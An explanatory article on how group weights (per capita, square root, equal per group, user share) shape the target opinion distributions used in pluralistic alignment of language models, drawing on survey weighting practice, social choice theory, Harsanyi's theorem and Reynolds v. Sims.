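# Equal weight per person or equal weight per group: how opinions are weighted when AI models are matched to human populations

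## What is being weighted when a model is matched to human opinion?

A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to continue a passage word by word. People ask these models questions on which humans disagree, such as whether a government should raise taxes, whether euthanasia is acceptable, and what part religion should play in law. Developers shape the answers in a later stage of training, mostly using the judgments of annotators, who compare candidate responses. Researchers call the effort to bring a model's behaviour into line with human intentions and values *alignment*. When people disagree, alignment requires a rule for combining their opinions. When they also belong to nations, cultures or demographic groups of very unequal size, the rule must also set how much each group contributes. Pollsters who combine national surveys and the drafters of federal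 constitutions worked on the same problem long before language models existed.

### Three ways for a model to reflect disagreement

The people whose opinions a model should reflect make up its *reference population*. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways of reflecting them. A model with *Overton pluralism* (after the "Overton window", the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time) presents every reasonable answer to a question. A model with *steerable pluralism* adopts a particular perspective on request, such as that of a philosophical school or one country's public. A model with *distributional pluralism* gives each answer as often as the reference population does. If 30 per cent of that population would answer yes, about 300 out of 1,000 runs of the question should return yes. Sorensen and colleagues recommend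 distributional pluralism for simulating populations and piloting surveys, but consider it a poor fit where an operator needs tight control over the model's behaviour.

A *group weight* is the share of the combined result that comes from one group's opinions; all group weights sum to one. Steerable pluralism hardly involves them. Someone who asks for the view of the Japanese public wants Japanese answers, so Brazil's population doesn't matter, although the question of how to weight groups may arise again among Japan's own regions and generations.

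In Overton pluralism, the weights affect whether borderline opinions fall inside the window. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population would agree", and they propose a minimum threshold of support as one way to apply the test. An opinion might have 8 million supporters in a country of 10 million and none in the other two countries of a reference population of 1.74 billion. Its support would be under 0.5 per cent with equal weight per person but 27 per cent with equal weight per country, so most thresholds would exclude it in the first case and include it in the second.

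Distributional pluralism depends on the weights because it aims to match a model's outputs to a *target distribution*, the share that each answer should have. Computing those shares for a divided population requires deciding who belongs to it and how much each part counts. Sorensen and colleagues asked whose distribution a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT should match, and left the question open. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) lists global users, local communities, domain experts and historically marginalised groups among the candidates. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish what a model should do with disagreement from whose preferences define success, and treat a claim about pluralism as incomplete until it states both.

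Training methods with no explicit target distribution also weight opinions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model, a second program that scores responses as the annotators would, and then adjust the language model so that its responses earn high scores. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) describes the usual pipeline as pooling all evaluators' raw feedback and fitting one collective model to it. A group's weight is then roughly the share of comparisons its members supplied, even if no one chose that share. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, observe that a single reward model for all annotators inadvertently favours the dominant groups.

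### The mixture formula and the main weighting schemes

The target distribution is a weighted average of the groups' own answer distributions:

T(y) = Σ w(g) × P(y | g), summed over all groups g

Here T(y) is the share of answer y in the target, w(g) is the weight of group g, and P(y | g) is the share of that group's members who give answer y. Wu and Bodhwani weight each group by its share of the population and require that the groups cover everyone without overlapping. They also warn that a model can match the total while misrepresenting every group. In their example, two groups have equal weight, and an option is favoured by 80 per cent of the first and 20 per cent of the second. A model that swaps these two figures still reproduces the overall figure of 50 per cent.

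The formula accepts any weights that sum to one. Four schemes recur in the debate:

- *Per-capita weighting* makes each group's weight proportional to the number of people in it.
- *Equal-per-group weighting* gives every group the same weight, whatever its size.
- *Square-root weighting* makes the weight proportional to the square root of the group's size.
- *User-share weighting* makes the weight proportional to the group's share of the model's users.

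User shares have to come from data on who uses the model. The other schemes follow from population figures alone, and all belong to one family. If N(g) is the number of people in group g, then

w(g) = N(g)^a / Σ N(h)^a, where the sum runs over all groups h

The formula gives per-capita weights when a = 1, square-root weights when a = 1/2, and equal group weights when a = 0. A group's *influence per person* is its weight divided by its number of members. This is proportional to N(g)^(a−1), so it is the same for everyone when a = 1 and falls with group size when a is smaller. When a is between 0 and 1, a larger group has more total weight but less per member, a pattern known in the literature on parliaments as *degressive proportionality*.

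To see why the choice of weights matters, suppose three countries have 1,400 million, 330 million and 10 million inhabitants, and people in each are asked whether they support a proposal. In the largest country 30 per cent do, in the middle one 60 per cent, and in the smallest 80 per cent. Suppose also that 20 per cent of the model's users come from the largest country, 75 per cent from the middle one and 5 per cent from the smallest.

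| Scheme | Weights: largest, middle, smallest (%) | Support in the target | Leading answer | Influence of a person in the smallest country, relative to one in the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per capita (a = 1) | 80.5, 19.0, 0.6 | 36% | No | 1 |
| Square root (a = 1/2) | 63.7, 30.9, 5.4 | 42% | No | 12 |
| Equal per group (a = 0) | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 57% | Yes | 140 |
| User share (invented) | 20, 75, 5 | 55% | Yes | 35 |

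Support in the example's target ranges from 36 to 57 per cent depending only on the weighting, with the same opinions and accurate surveys throughout. Under per-capita weighting, the smallest country could swing from unanimous rejection to unanimous support and move the target by only about half a percentage point. Equal weighting gives that country a third of the total weight, and each of its inhabitants 140 times the influence of a person in the largest country. Under the invented user shares, the middle country gains the most total weight, holding three quarters of it with a fifth of the people.

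If a model samples its answers in the target's proportions, the choice of weights changes how often it says yes. Out of 100 people who ask, 36 receive a yes under per-capita weights and 57 under equal weights. A model that always gives the leading answer would instead tell all 100 no under per-capita weights and all 100 yes under equal weights. Within the power family, this second model always answers yes when the exponent is below about 0.18 and always no when it is above.

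Standard training pushes models towards the leading answer. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) writes the pooled preferences of all evaluators as the same kind of weighted sum, with each group weighted by its share of the population. It proves that when two groups want opposite things, RLHF without regularisation produces a model that gives only the larger group's answer, even if that group makes up barely more than half of the evaluators. A slight change in the shares can therefore switch the model entirely to the other answer. In practice, developers commonly add regularisation, a penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, which should make the switch less abrupt.

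Sorensen and colleagues compared base versions of Llama, Gemma and GPT-3 models with versions that had undergone alignment training. They measured how closely each model's answers matched the share of people choosing each answer, and in nearly every pair the aligned version was further from the human shares. For one Gemma model, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52, where zero means identical shares. The aligned models' answers also became less varied. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the paper presents the comparison as initial support for a hypothesis.

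### Weights as a norm and weights as a correction

So far, a weight has expressed a judgment about whose opinions should count, and how much. Statisticians also use weights to correct a sample that doesn't resemble the population it came from. If people under 30 make up a fifth of a country's adults but only a tenth of the people interviewed, each young respondent should count double. These weights help estimate a fact, what the country's adults think, and census figures show how far the sample's makeup differs from the population's.

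Survey organisations often supply both kinds of weight in the same data file. The European Social Survey's *Weighting*, a guide for analysts of that cross-national survey, describes two weights that correct the sample within each country. The design weight compensates for some people's higher chance of selection, and the post-stratification weight brings the sample into line with the country's make-up by age, gender, education and region. A third, the population weight, is the country's number of inhabitants aged 15 and over divided by the product of 10,000 and the number of interviews. If each country in the example above had supplied 1,000 interviews, and the population figures counted only people aged 15 and over, each interview would have a population weight of 140 in the largest country, 33 in the middle one and 1 in the smallest. Without this weight, the European Social Survey warns,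 pooled figures might be biased towards smaller countries.

Pooling equal samples without weights gives 57 per cent support in the example. Calling that figure "biased" assumes that it should describe the average person, but it is exactly right for the average country. The World Values Survey, another cross-national programme, supplies a multiplier that gives countries equal weight. Its German sample of 2017–18 has 1,528 respondents, each with an "equilibration weight" of 0.654, according to IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023), an entry in the catalogue of the International Household Survey Network. The Romanian entry, IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), lists 1,257 respondents at 0.796 each. Multiplying respondents by weight gives about 1,000 for each country, although Germany has more than four times as many inhabitants as Romania. An analyst who applies this multiplier and pools the countries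 is using equal-per-group weighting, perhaps without realising it.

The survey statistician Leslie Kish thought that statistics could not settle which multiplier is right. In *Cumulating/Combining population surveys*, Kish (1999) listed six ways of handling national figures, including equal weights, weights by sample size and weights by population, and argued that the choice should depend chiefly on what the combination has to represent. He leaned towards population weights and suspected that equal weights were popular because people hadn't thought enough about the choice, but he admitted that he could not support his preferences on technical grounds. Neither population weights nor equal weights seemed adequate to him for countries as large as China and India, and he advised treating each as a separate entity from the rest of Asia.

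The DHS Program, which runs demographic and health surveys in many countries, avoids the choice by reporting each survey separately. On its user forum, a staff member offers analysts the same two options, population or equal weights, and cautions that with population weights a single large country such as India or Nigeria will usually dominate the results. Kish also objected to separate reporting, because readers looking at a row of national bars tend to form a simple mean, which in effect gives each country equal weight. Separate reporting is also not possible for a model that has to answer a question with one distribution when the user has named no country.

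Pooling annotation data weights each group by its sample size by default. Kish accepted such weights where all the samples come from essentially the same population. Elsewhere, he noted, sample sizes depend mostly on arbitrary and haphazard factors, and equal weights may well be better. If three quarters of a developer's annotators live in one country because recruitment was easy there, the resulting weight doesn't correct for anything or reflect a view about whose opinions should count.

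Whether a developer should treat reweighting as a repair or as a judgment depends on the annotators' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may hold some authority, as a "mini-legislature" whose decisions bind the developer because its members represent the wider population. When a majority and a minority of annotators have very different preferences, Coyne sees little reason for further weighting if annotators merely stand in for the designers, but thinks weighting by group membership may be appropriate if they provide evidence or hold authority.

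The reasons for weighting would differ, though. If annotators are evidence of what a community believes, weights correct for an unrepresentative panel, and a representative one would not need them. If annotators hold authority, weights are like seats in a legislature, and someone must decide how many each group gets even if the sample is perfect. When the community is the whole world, treating annotators as evidence also requires a decision about whether the world's opinion is that of the average person or the average nation.

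Confusing the two uses can lead to misreading an experiment. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates a country's answers to survey questions by having a model generate the views of many demographic groups and then combining them. It compares population weights, equal weights and "inverse" weights, which favour small groups (in the three-country example, inverse weights would put support at 67 per cent), and describes the three as different assumptions about representation. Equal weights performed best overall, by a small margin, but they were judged by closeness to the country's actual survey results, a target fixed before any weighting began. The model's errors were larger for groups with more weight, so giving those groups less influence improved the estimate. This is a finding about correction and doesn't support the view that small groups deserve more say than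 their numbers give them.

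## How much does the choice of weights change the target?

In the earlier example, the per-capita and equal-weighted targets differ by 21 percentage points because the three countries differ greatly in size and support for the proposal falls as population rises. If support had been unrelated to population, the two targets would have been the same, however strongly the countries disagreed.

### When size and opinion go together

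Let n be the number of groups, p(g) group g's share of the total population, and x(g) the percentage of that group who give a certain answer. The per-capita target for the answer is Σ p(g) x(g). The equal-weighted target is the simple mean, x̄ = (1/n) Σ x(g).

The covariance of two quantities shows whether they tend to rise together. It equals the mean of their product minus the product of their means. Population shares sum to one, so their mean is 1/n, and therefore

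Cov(p, x) = (1/n) Σ p(g) x(g) − (1/n) x̄

Multiplying both sides by n gives

per-capita target − equal-weighted target = n × Cov(p, x)

In the three-country example, the covariance is −6.9, and multiplying it by three gives the gap of −20.7 points. If the covariance were positive, the per-capita target would be higher than the equal-weighted one. The same derivation works with square-root weights in place of p(g). It applies to each answer separately, so two weighting schemes can produce the same target for one survey question and different targets for another.

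The effect of the choice also depends on how unequal the groups are in size. The *effective number of groups* summarises this inequality and equals one divided by the sum of the squared weights. Ten groups with equal weights have an effective number of 10. If one of them held almost all the weight, the effective number would be close to 1. Per-capita weights in the three-country example give 1.46.

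The effective number of countries under per-capita weights is about 14. According to Worldometer, a website that publishes population statistics, India has 17.79 per cent of the world's people in 2026, China has 17.02 per cent and the United States, in third place, has 4.20 per cent. The squared shares of the fifteen largest countries sum to 0.068. The others together can add at most 0.005, because none is larger than the fifteenth, so the effective number is between 13.6 and 14.7. India and China supply more than four fifths of the sum. Without them, the effective number would be above 30, which gives some support to Kish's advice to treat the two separately.

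The covariance formula can include the effective number directly. If r is the correlation between population share and opinion, s the standard deviation of opinion across groups, and E the effective number of groups under per-capita weights, then

gap = r × s × √(n/E − 1)

With about 200 countries and E at 14, the square root is 3.6. Suppose national levels of support typically lie about 15 points from their mean (s = 15). A correlation of 0.1 between size and support, which few analysts would notice on a scatter plot, would then separate the two targets by 5.5 points.

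India and China largely determine whether the correlation exists. Suppose support is A per cent in both countries and averages B per cent across the others, whether or not that average is weighted by population. The per-capita target is then 0.348A + 0.652B and the equal-weighted target is 0.01A + 0.99B, so they differ by about a third of the difference between A and B. If support in India and China is 15 points higher than elsewhere, the targets differ by about 5 points. If it is 15 points higher in India and 15 points lower in China, the two effects nearly cancel.

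If everyone in the fifteen largest countries held an opinion and nobody elsewhere did, it would have 64 per cent support under per-capita weights, but 7.5 per cent under equal weights for 200 countries. This is an extreme case, and real opinions don't divide so neatly, but it shows how far the two schemes could differ given the countries' populations.

The choice of weights can still change the target, though by less, if the reference population includes only the fifteen largest countries. India and China together would hold 54 per cent of the weight under per-capita weighting, 30 per cent under the square-root rule and 13 per cent under equal weights. The effective number of countries would be 6.0, 11.8 and 15 respectively.

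### The arithmetic on published figures

Age and birth statistics for world regions illustrate the formula. They record facts about people rather than opinions, so the per-capita result can be checked against a known world figure. The regional numbers below come from *All countries*, a table by the French institute for demographic studies (INED), which takes them from *World Population Prospects 2024*, the edition the United Nations still presents as its flagship. The last three rows apply the weighting schemes.

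| Region or scheme | Population (millions) | Aged 65 or over (%) | Births per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 1,585 | 3.8 | 30.0 |
| Asia | 4,863 | 10.5 | 13.3 |
| Europe | 743 | 21.4 | 8.3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 672 | 10.5 | 13.6 |
| Northern America | 390 | 19.0 | 10.4 |
| Oceania | 47 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| Per-capita weights | | 10.6 | 15.9 |
| Square-root weights | | 11.7 | 15.9 |
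| Equal weights | | 13.2 | 15.1 |

For the share of older people, the per-capita calculation is

0.191 × 3.8 + 0.586 × 10.5 + 0.090 × 21.4 + 0.081 × 10.5 + 0.047 × 19.0 + 0.006 × 14.1 = 10.6

This matches INED's figure for the world. The equal-weighted figure is the mean of the six percentages, 13.2 per cent. Square-root weights, which give Asia 37 per cent of the total weight and Oceania 4 per cent, produce a figure of 11.7 per cent.

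Each region's contribution to the gap is its excess weight under the per-capita scheme multiplied by its distance from the simple mean, or (p(g) − 1/n) × (x(g) − x̄). Asia contributes the most, 1.1 of the 2.6 points, because it has 59 per cent of the world's people but only one sixth of the equal weights, and a smaller share of older people than the average region. Northern America (0.7 points) and Europe (0.6) come next because they have relatively old populations and gain weight when every region counts the same.

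Equal weights therefore change the target's age profile as well as its geography. The weighted population is older than the real one, so older people's answers would also gain weight on questions where the old and the young disagree. A developer might want more weight for Europe or Oceania without having any view about how much influence older people should have.

Birth rates vary even more between regions, from 8.3 to 30.0 per 1,000 people, yet the three schemes differ by less than one birth per 1,000 people. Asia's low rate and large population lower the per-capita figure by 0.7. Northern America, Europe and Africa raise it by 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Northern America and Europe raise it because they have low rates and little weight, and Africa because it has a high rate and slightly more than a sixth of the world's people. The correlation between population share and the birth rate is only 0.11,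 compared with −0.38 between population share and the share of older people.

Opinion surveys more often report how answers vary with wealth or religion than with population size. Pew Research Center's *Views of China and Xi Are Improving Globally* (2026) finds that people in wealthier countries, such as Australia, Japan and South Korea, tend to view China more negatively, with Singapore a clear exception. Such a pattern makes the two targets differ only if the wealthier countries also differ in population size from the rest. If the reference population includes India, per-capita weights would give India several times the combined weight of Australia, Japan and South Korea, whereas equal weights per country would give those three together three times India's weight. How far the targets differ would then depend largely on Indian opinion.

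### How survey organisations combine countries

The large cross-national surveys use different default weights. The European Social Survey recommends an "analysis weight" for every analysis. *Guide to Using Weights and Sample Design Indicators with ESS Data* (Kaminska, 2020) defines it as the post-stratification weight, which corrects each national sample, multiplied by the population weight, which accounts for each country's population size. The guide also offers the post-stratification weight alone for studying one country or comparing several. Both weights should give the same estimates in those cases, because everyone in a country has the same population weight and it cancels out. The estimates differ only when an analyst pools countries, where following the recommendation means weighting per capita.

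The AmericasBarometer, a survey of countries in the Americas, has the opposite default. AmericasBarometer (2025) describes a weight that scales each national study to 1,500 respondents, regardless of how many people were interviewed or live in the country. Each country is scaled separately for each year, so if an analyst pools several years, a country that took part in ten rounds has ten times the weight of one that took part once.

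The World Values Survey supplies an equilibration weight, which gives each country the same total, and a population weight. IHSN lists an equilibration weight of 0.8333 for each of 1,200 Philippine respondents, for a total of 1,000. For China, it also lists a population weight of about 458,827 for each of 3,036 respondents, for a total of 1.393 billion people. An interview in China would count 0.4 times as much as one in the Philippines under equilibration weights and more than four times as much under population weights.

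Combining surveys can also create unintended weights. The World Values Survey's *WVS/EVS Joint 2017 file* (2024) merges its seventh wave with the European Values Study and contains 102 surveys from 92 countries and territories. Ten countries, including Germany, Russia and Romania, were in both programmes. An analyst who gave every survey the same weight would count those ten twice. Countries that neither programme reached have no weight under any scheme, unless the analyst estimates their opinions some other way.

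Pew Research Center mostly reports medians. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) defines the median as the middle number when all the national percentages are in order, and uses it to help readers see overall patterns. The median counts each country once, regardless of population, so it is an equal-per-group scheme, although extreme results affect it differently. In the three-country example, the median is 60 per cent, the level of support in the middle-sized country, and it would stay the same if support in the largest country rose from 30 to 59 per cent.

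The median also depends on which countries are included. Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (2026) reports medians across 36 countries, excluding the United States, for views on whether the American and Chinese governments respect their people's freedoms.

Medians across countries work better in a newspaper chart than as a target distribution, because they needn't add up to 100 per cent. Poushter and colleagues report medians of 34 per cent more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, 42 per cent equally concerned and excited, and 16 per cent more excited than concerned, which add up to 92 per cent. Some people gave no answer, but the total could differ from 100 even if everyone had answered, because the middle country for one answer may not be the middle country for another. A developer would have to rescale the medians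 before a model could sample from them, and the rescaled figures would no longer be an average of the countries' figures under any set of weights.

In the three-country example, support is 36 per cent under the European Social Survey's default weighting, 57 per cent under the AmericasBarometer's and 60 per cent under Pew's. An AI developer who uses a ready-made "world average" also adopts one of these weighting conventions.

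The choice of weights can also affect how researchers judge a model. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared models' answers to 144 World Values Survey questions with those of people in 66 countries and regions. They took the average human distribution as a hypothetical ideal and asked whether a model was closer to each country than that average was. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored almost the same for the United States (0.897) as for Chile (0.895), where 1 means identical answers. But they judged it appropriately aligned with the United States and under-aligned with Chile, because the average is closer to Chilean opinion than to American opinion. Weighting countries by population instead of equally would move the average towards India and China, and might change some of these verdicts.

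### The cost in precision

Weights also affect how accurately a survey can estimate the target. Kish's *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted respondents who would give the same precision as a weighted sample:

effective size = (sum of respondents' weights)² / (sum of their squared weights)

The formula assumes random sampling and answers that vary about equally within every group. When every group has the same number of respondents, the effective sample size is that number multiplied by the effective number of groups. With 1,000 respondents in each of the three example countries, the effective sample size is 3,000 under equal weights, 1,983 under square-root weights and 1,463 under per-capita weights. The per-capita figure is lowest because four fifths of the weight falls on the 1,000 people in the largest country, while the 1,000 in the smallest contribute almost nothing.

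For an answer that half the population gives, per-capita weights widen the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence from 1.8 to 2.6 points. This increase is small compared with the 21-point gap between the two targets, and a more precise estimate for the average country does not help someone who wants to know about the average person. With 1,000 respondents in each of 200 countries, per-capita weights would still give an effective sample of about 14,000 and a margin of error below one point.

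Errors that more interviews cannot reduce are a bigger concern, because per-capita weights make the target depend heavily on a few national surveys, such as India's. *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, a description of the merged file by the German data archive GESIS, reports that World Values Survey interviewers in India worked only in Hindi. Many Indians speak other languages. The same document dates the interviews to 2023, five years after the fieldwork in China. Pew Research Center (2026) cautions that some of its 2023 Indian results are not directly comparable with its current ones, because the share of people who gave no answer differed greatly. If problems like these made the Indian survey overstate support by 5 points, a per-capita world target would rise by 0.9 points and an equal-weighted one by 0.025.

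A developer who collects new data can avoid much of the loss of precision by deciding on the weights first. Three ways of dividing 3,000 interviews among the example countries lead to these effective sizes:

| Interviews: largest, middle, smallest country | Effective size, per-capita target | Effective size, equal-weighted target |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 1,463 | 3,000 |
| 1,911, 928, 161 | about 2,650 | about 1,150 |
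| 2,414, 569, 17 | 3,000 | about 150 |

National surveys resemble the first row. Kaminska notes that the European Social Survey sets a minimum effective sample size so that estimates from participating countries have similar precision, which suits comparing countries better than pooling them. The third row, with interviews in proportion to population, is best for a per-capita target, but it leaves only 17 people to represent the smallest country, too few for an equal-weighted target or for reliable statements about that country. The second row allocates interviews in proportion to the square root of population and keeps both targets usable, so a developer who has not yet chosen the weights might reasonably start there.

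## Why count every person equally?

Per-capita weighting counts every person's opinion equally. A developer who gives smaller groups more influence per person has to explain why someone's nationality or demographic group should change how much their opinion matters. The case for counting people equally draws on voting theory, utilitarian ethics and American constitutional law, and in all three it depends on a premise critics can reject.

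### Anonymity

Social choice theory studies rules for turning individual preferences into a collective decision. One of its standard conditions is *anonymity*, which requires the decision to stay the same if two people swap preferences. The condition goes back to the mathematician Kenneth May's *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952), which covers choices between two alternatives, x and y. In the notation set out in Hansen's *Kenneth O. May* (2009), each person contributes 1 for preferring x, −1 for preferring y, or 0 for being indifferent, and a group decision function turns these numbers into a single 1, −1 or 0 for the group.

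May proved that simple majority decision is the only such function that meets four conditions. It must give a result for every combination of preferences, be anonymous, and be neutral between the alternatives, so that if everyone reverses their preference, the result reverses too. It must also respond to changes of mind, so that if the group is tied or already favours x, and one person moves towards x, the group then favours x.

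A vote in which every country has the same total weight meets every condition of May's theorem except anonymity. Critics of per-capita weighting can therefore accept the other conditions and disagree with its defenders only about anonymity.

A target distribution doesn't pick a winner, so the full theorem does not apply to it. But anonymity is enough to determine the weights. If a person in group g who says yes exchanges answers with a person in group h who says no, the share of yes changes by

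w(h)/N(h) − w(g)/N(g)

This is the difference between the two groups' influence per person. Anonymity requires it to be zero for every pair of groups, and only per-capita weighting achieves that. In the three-country example, suppose a million supporters in the smallest country exchanged opinions with a million opponents in the largest. The total number of supporters would not change, so the per-capita target would stay at 36 per cent, but the equal-weighted target would fall from 57 to 53 per cent.

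Later work has strengthened the case for majority rule, but it assumes anonymity and doesn't argue for it. Dasgupta and Maskin (1998), in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*, considered choices among more than two alternatives, where a rule can rank x above y, y above z and z above x. They proved that in a large population, whenever any anonymous and neutral rule that respects unanimous preferences avoids such cycles, majority rule avoids them too. Someone who believes in the equality of nations could propose a parallel condition, that the result must stay the same if two countries swap their entire distributions of opinion. Equal weights per country would satisfy it. The theorems cannot show whether anonymity should apply to people or to countries.

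### Harsanyi's theorem and impartiality

One reason to give equal weight to each person rather than each country is that people, not countries, are better or worse off. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi derived a formula for combining individual welfare. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, earlier utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick had taken for granted that welfare should be summed across people, and Harsanyi was the first to give compelling arguments for it.

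His theorem assumes that each person has consistent preferences among risky prospects, in the sense of expected utility theory, and that society's preferences are consistent in the same way. It also assumes that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. Social welfare W must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, up to a constant:

W = Σ a(i) × U(i), summed over all persons i

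These assumptions don't require the coefficients a(i) to be equal. A sum in which each person in the smallest example country has 140 times the coefficient of a person in the largest also satisfies them. Equal coefficients don't have a clear meaning yet, because the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary. If we double the numbers that represent someone's utility and halve their coefficient, W stays the same.

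Equal weights therefore require a common unit of utility and a premise of impartiality. Harsanyi expressed impartiality through an observer who chooses between social arrangements with an equal chance of being any person in them. The observer's expected utility is the mean of everyone's utility, so every coefficient is 1/n. In the three-country example, this observer has an 80.5 per cent chance of living in the largest country. If the observer instead drew a country at random, with equal chances, and then a person within it, the same reasoning would give every country equal weight. The thought experiment supports per-capita weights because its lottery is over people. That choice is natural if the aim is to promote welfare, but it is not neutral for someone who thinks nations have claims of their own.

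Harsanyi's formula also adds up strengths of preference, which a count of answers leaves out. In the example, 36 per cent of people support the proposal and 64 per cent don't. If every supporter would gain two units of utility from it and every opponent would lose one, total welfare would rise even though most people oppose it, because each 100 people would gain 72 units and lose 64. Together, the theorem and impartiality support giving people's interests equal weight. They support a headcount of opinions only when answers are a reasonable guide to interests and the strength of feeling is similar on both sides.

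### One person, one vote

In *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution requires state legislatures to give people equal influence. Alabama had not redrawn its legislative districts for over 60 years, and senators representing 25.1 per cent of its people could form a majority in the state senate. A proposed amendment would have weighted groups equally by giving each of the 67 counties one senator, although the most populous county had about 59 times as many people as the least populous. Senators representing only 19.4 per cent of the people could then have formed a majority.

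The Court rejected the amendment along with the existing districts. It reasoned that a law multiplying people's votes in one area by two, five or ten would clearly be unconstitutional, and that giving unequal populations the same number of seats has the same effect. "Legislators represent people, not trees or acres," Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote. States could still make small departures from equality, such as to keep districts within existing local boundaries, as long as population remained the controlling consideration.

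Defenders of the amendment pointed to the United States Senate, where every state has two seats. The Court replied that this arrangement was a compromise among formerly independent states, and that the constitutional convention might have failed without it. Alabama's counties, by contrast, had never been sovereign, and the state had created them for administrative convenience. Age brackets and income bands in a target distribution are like counties, because they were never sovereign either. Nations are sovereign, so the judgment gives much less support to weighting them by population. But it doesn't establish that sovereign units deserve equal weight, because the Court treated the Senate as a compromise needed to form a union, and nations have made no comparable agreement about language models.

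The Court's argument also assumes that all voters, as citizens of one state, stand in the same relation to its legislature. People in different countries do not share a legislature, and a model's answers are not laws. The argument applies to a model only to the extent that the model affects people everywhere in much the same way.

In his dissent, partly reprinted in Teaching American History's *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), Justice John Marshall Harlan said the majority's reasoning amounted to the tautology that "equal" means "equal". He argued from the Fourteenth Amendment's text and history that it left apportionment to the states. His complaint about tautology also has some force outside the law, because someone who favours equality still has to say whether people or groups should be equal.

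### Do a few populous countries dominate?

A common objection to weighting every person equally is that India and China, with 17.8 and 17.0 per cent of the world's people, would supply more than a third of the opinions the model is matched to. The seven largest countries by population have 51.5 per cent of the world's people, according to Worldometer's figures for 2024.

Large countries would dominate if each engaged in *bloc voting*, casting its whole weight for a single answer. Per-capita weighting instead divides a country's weight according to how its people answer. If Indians split 60 to 40 on a question, they add 10.7 points to the yes share and 7.1 points to the no share, and an Indian who says no has exactly as much influence as a Norwegian who says no. The seven most populous countries can outvote everyone else only if their inhabitants are almost unanimous, both within each country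 and across the group, which includes India, Pakistan, China and the United States. Much of the apparent dominance also depends on where borders lie, because per-capita weights give the same target if a large country splits into many small ones.

If every country had equal weight, most of the influence would go to the many countries outside the fifteen most populous, even though they have little more than a third of the world's people.

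The objection is stronger when people within a country hold fairly similar opinions, perhaps because they share the same schools, broadcasters and laws. India and China can then shift the target a long way together, and a model that always gives the most common answer might give theirs to everyone. Some theorists see this correlation within countries as a reason to prefer a compromise such as the square-root rule.

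### What averaging does to minorities

Another objection is that a group that is always outnumbered will always lose. The best-known test case in machine learning comes from the Moral Machine, a website that asked people what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid harming someone. In each session, a visitor faced 13 dilemmas and chose which of two groups of characters the car should sacrifice. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad, Awad and colleagues, 2017) used 18,254,285 of these choices, from 1,303,778 voters, to build a system that would decide on the voters' behalf.

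One system describes each outcome by a list of features and estimates how much importance each voter attaches to each feature. It averages these estimates across voters, giving each voter equal weight, and chooses the outcome that scores highest under the average.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed the averaging step in a simplified population. A minority makes up a share α of the people, everyone within each group has the same preference vector, and the pairs of outcomes are random and point in no particular direction. Two vectors at an angle φ then disagree about a fraction φ/180° of the pairs. If the average vector lies at an angle ψ from the majority's, the minority wins a fraction ψ/φ of the disputed cases, where

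tan ψ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ)

Evaluating the formula for three sizes of minority and three levels of disagreement gives these results:

| Minority's share of the people | Disputes won if the groups disagree on a third of cases | On half of cases | On five sixths of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.7% | 7.0% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 28.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| 45% | 44.5% | 43.7% | 36.4% |

The minority always wins less than its proportional share, and the shortfall grows with disagreement, because opposed vectors largely cancel and the remainder points in the majority's direction. Small minorities lose the most. When the groups disagree on five sixths of cases, a minority of 45 per cent wins about four fifths of its proportional share, while a minority of 10 per cent wins less than a quarter of its share.

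These figures assume honest answers. If people exaggerate their preferences to pull the average towards their own view, the majority can always cancel the minority's influence completely. Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority wins every dispute in any stable outcome where neither side randomises its reports. Such an outcome exists when a minority of 10 per cent disagrees with the majority on up to about 96 per cent of cases, or a minority of 45 per cent on up to about 70 per cent. Beyond those limits, at least one side always has a reason to change its report. The model is simplified, since real groups are divided internally and few voters could work out the best exaggeration. However, Feffer and colleagues contend that variation within groups would not remove the problem.

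*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) found similar evidence in a small experiment on the real Moral Machine data. It compared a single combined model with rules that count voters' preferences separately. The combined model performed much like a rule that picks the outcome with the most approvals, which suggested a bias towards plurality and majority opinions.

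Every voter has the same weight in all of this work, and the minority loses because of how the system turns preferences into decisions. Feffer and colleagues point out that following the preferences of one randomly chosen person would let the minority win exactly its share of disputes and give nobody a reason to lie. Similarly, a model that samples each answer from a per-capita target gives a minority its share of the answers, which it would lose if the model always gave the most common answer. Economists have objected that random choice leaves too much to chance and is unsuitable for major decisions. This objection is stronger for a rule that every car must follow than for answers spread over millions of conversations, though each user still sees only one randomly chosen answer.

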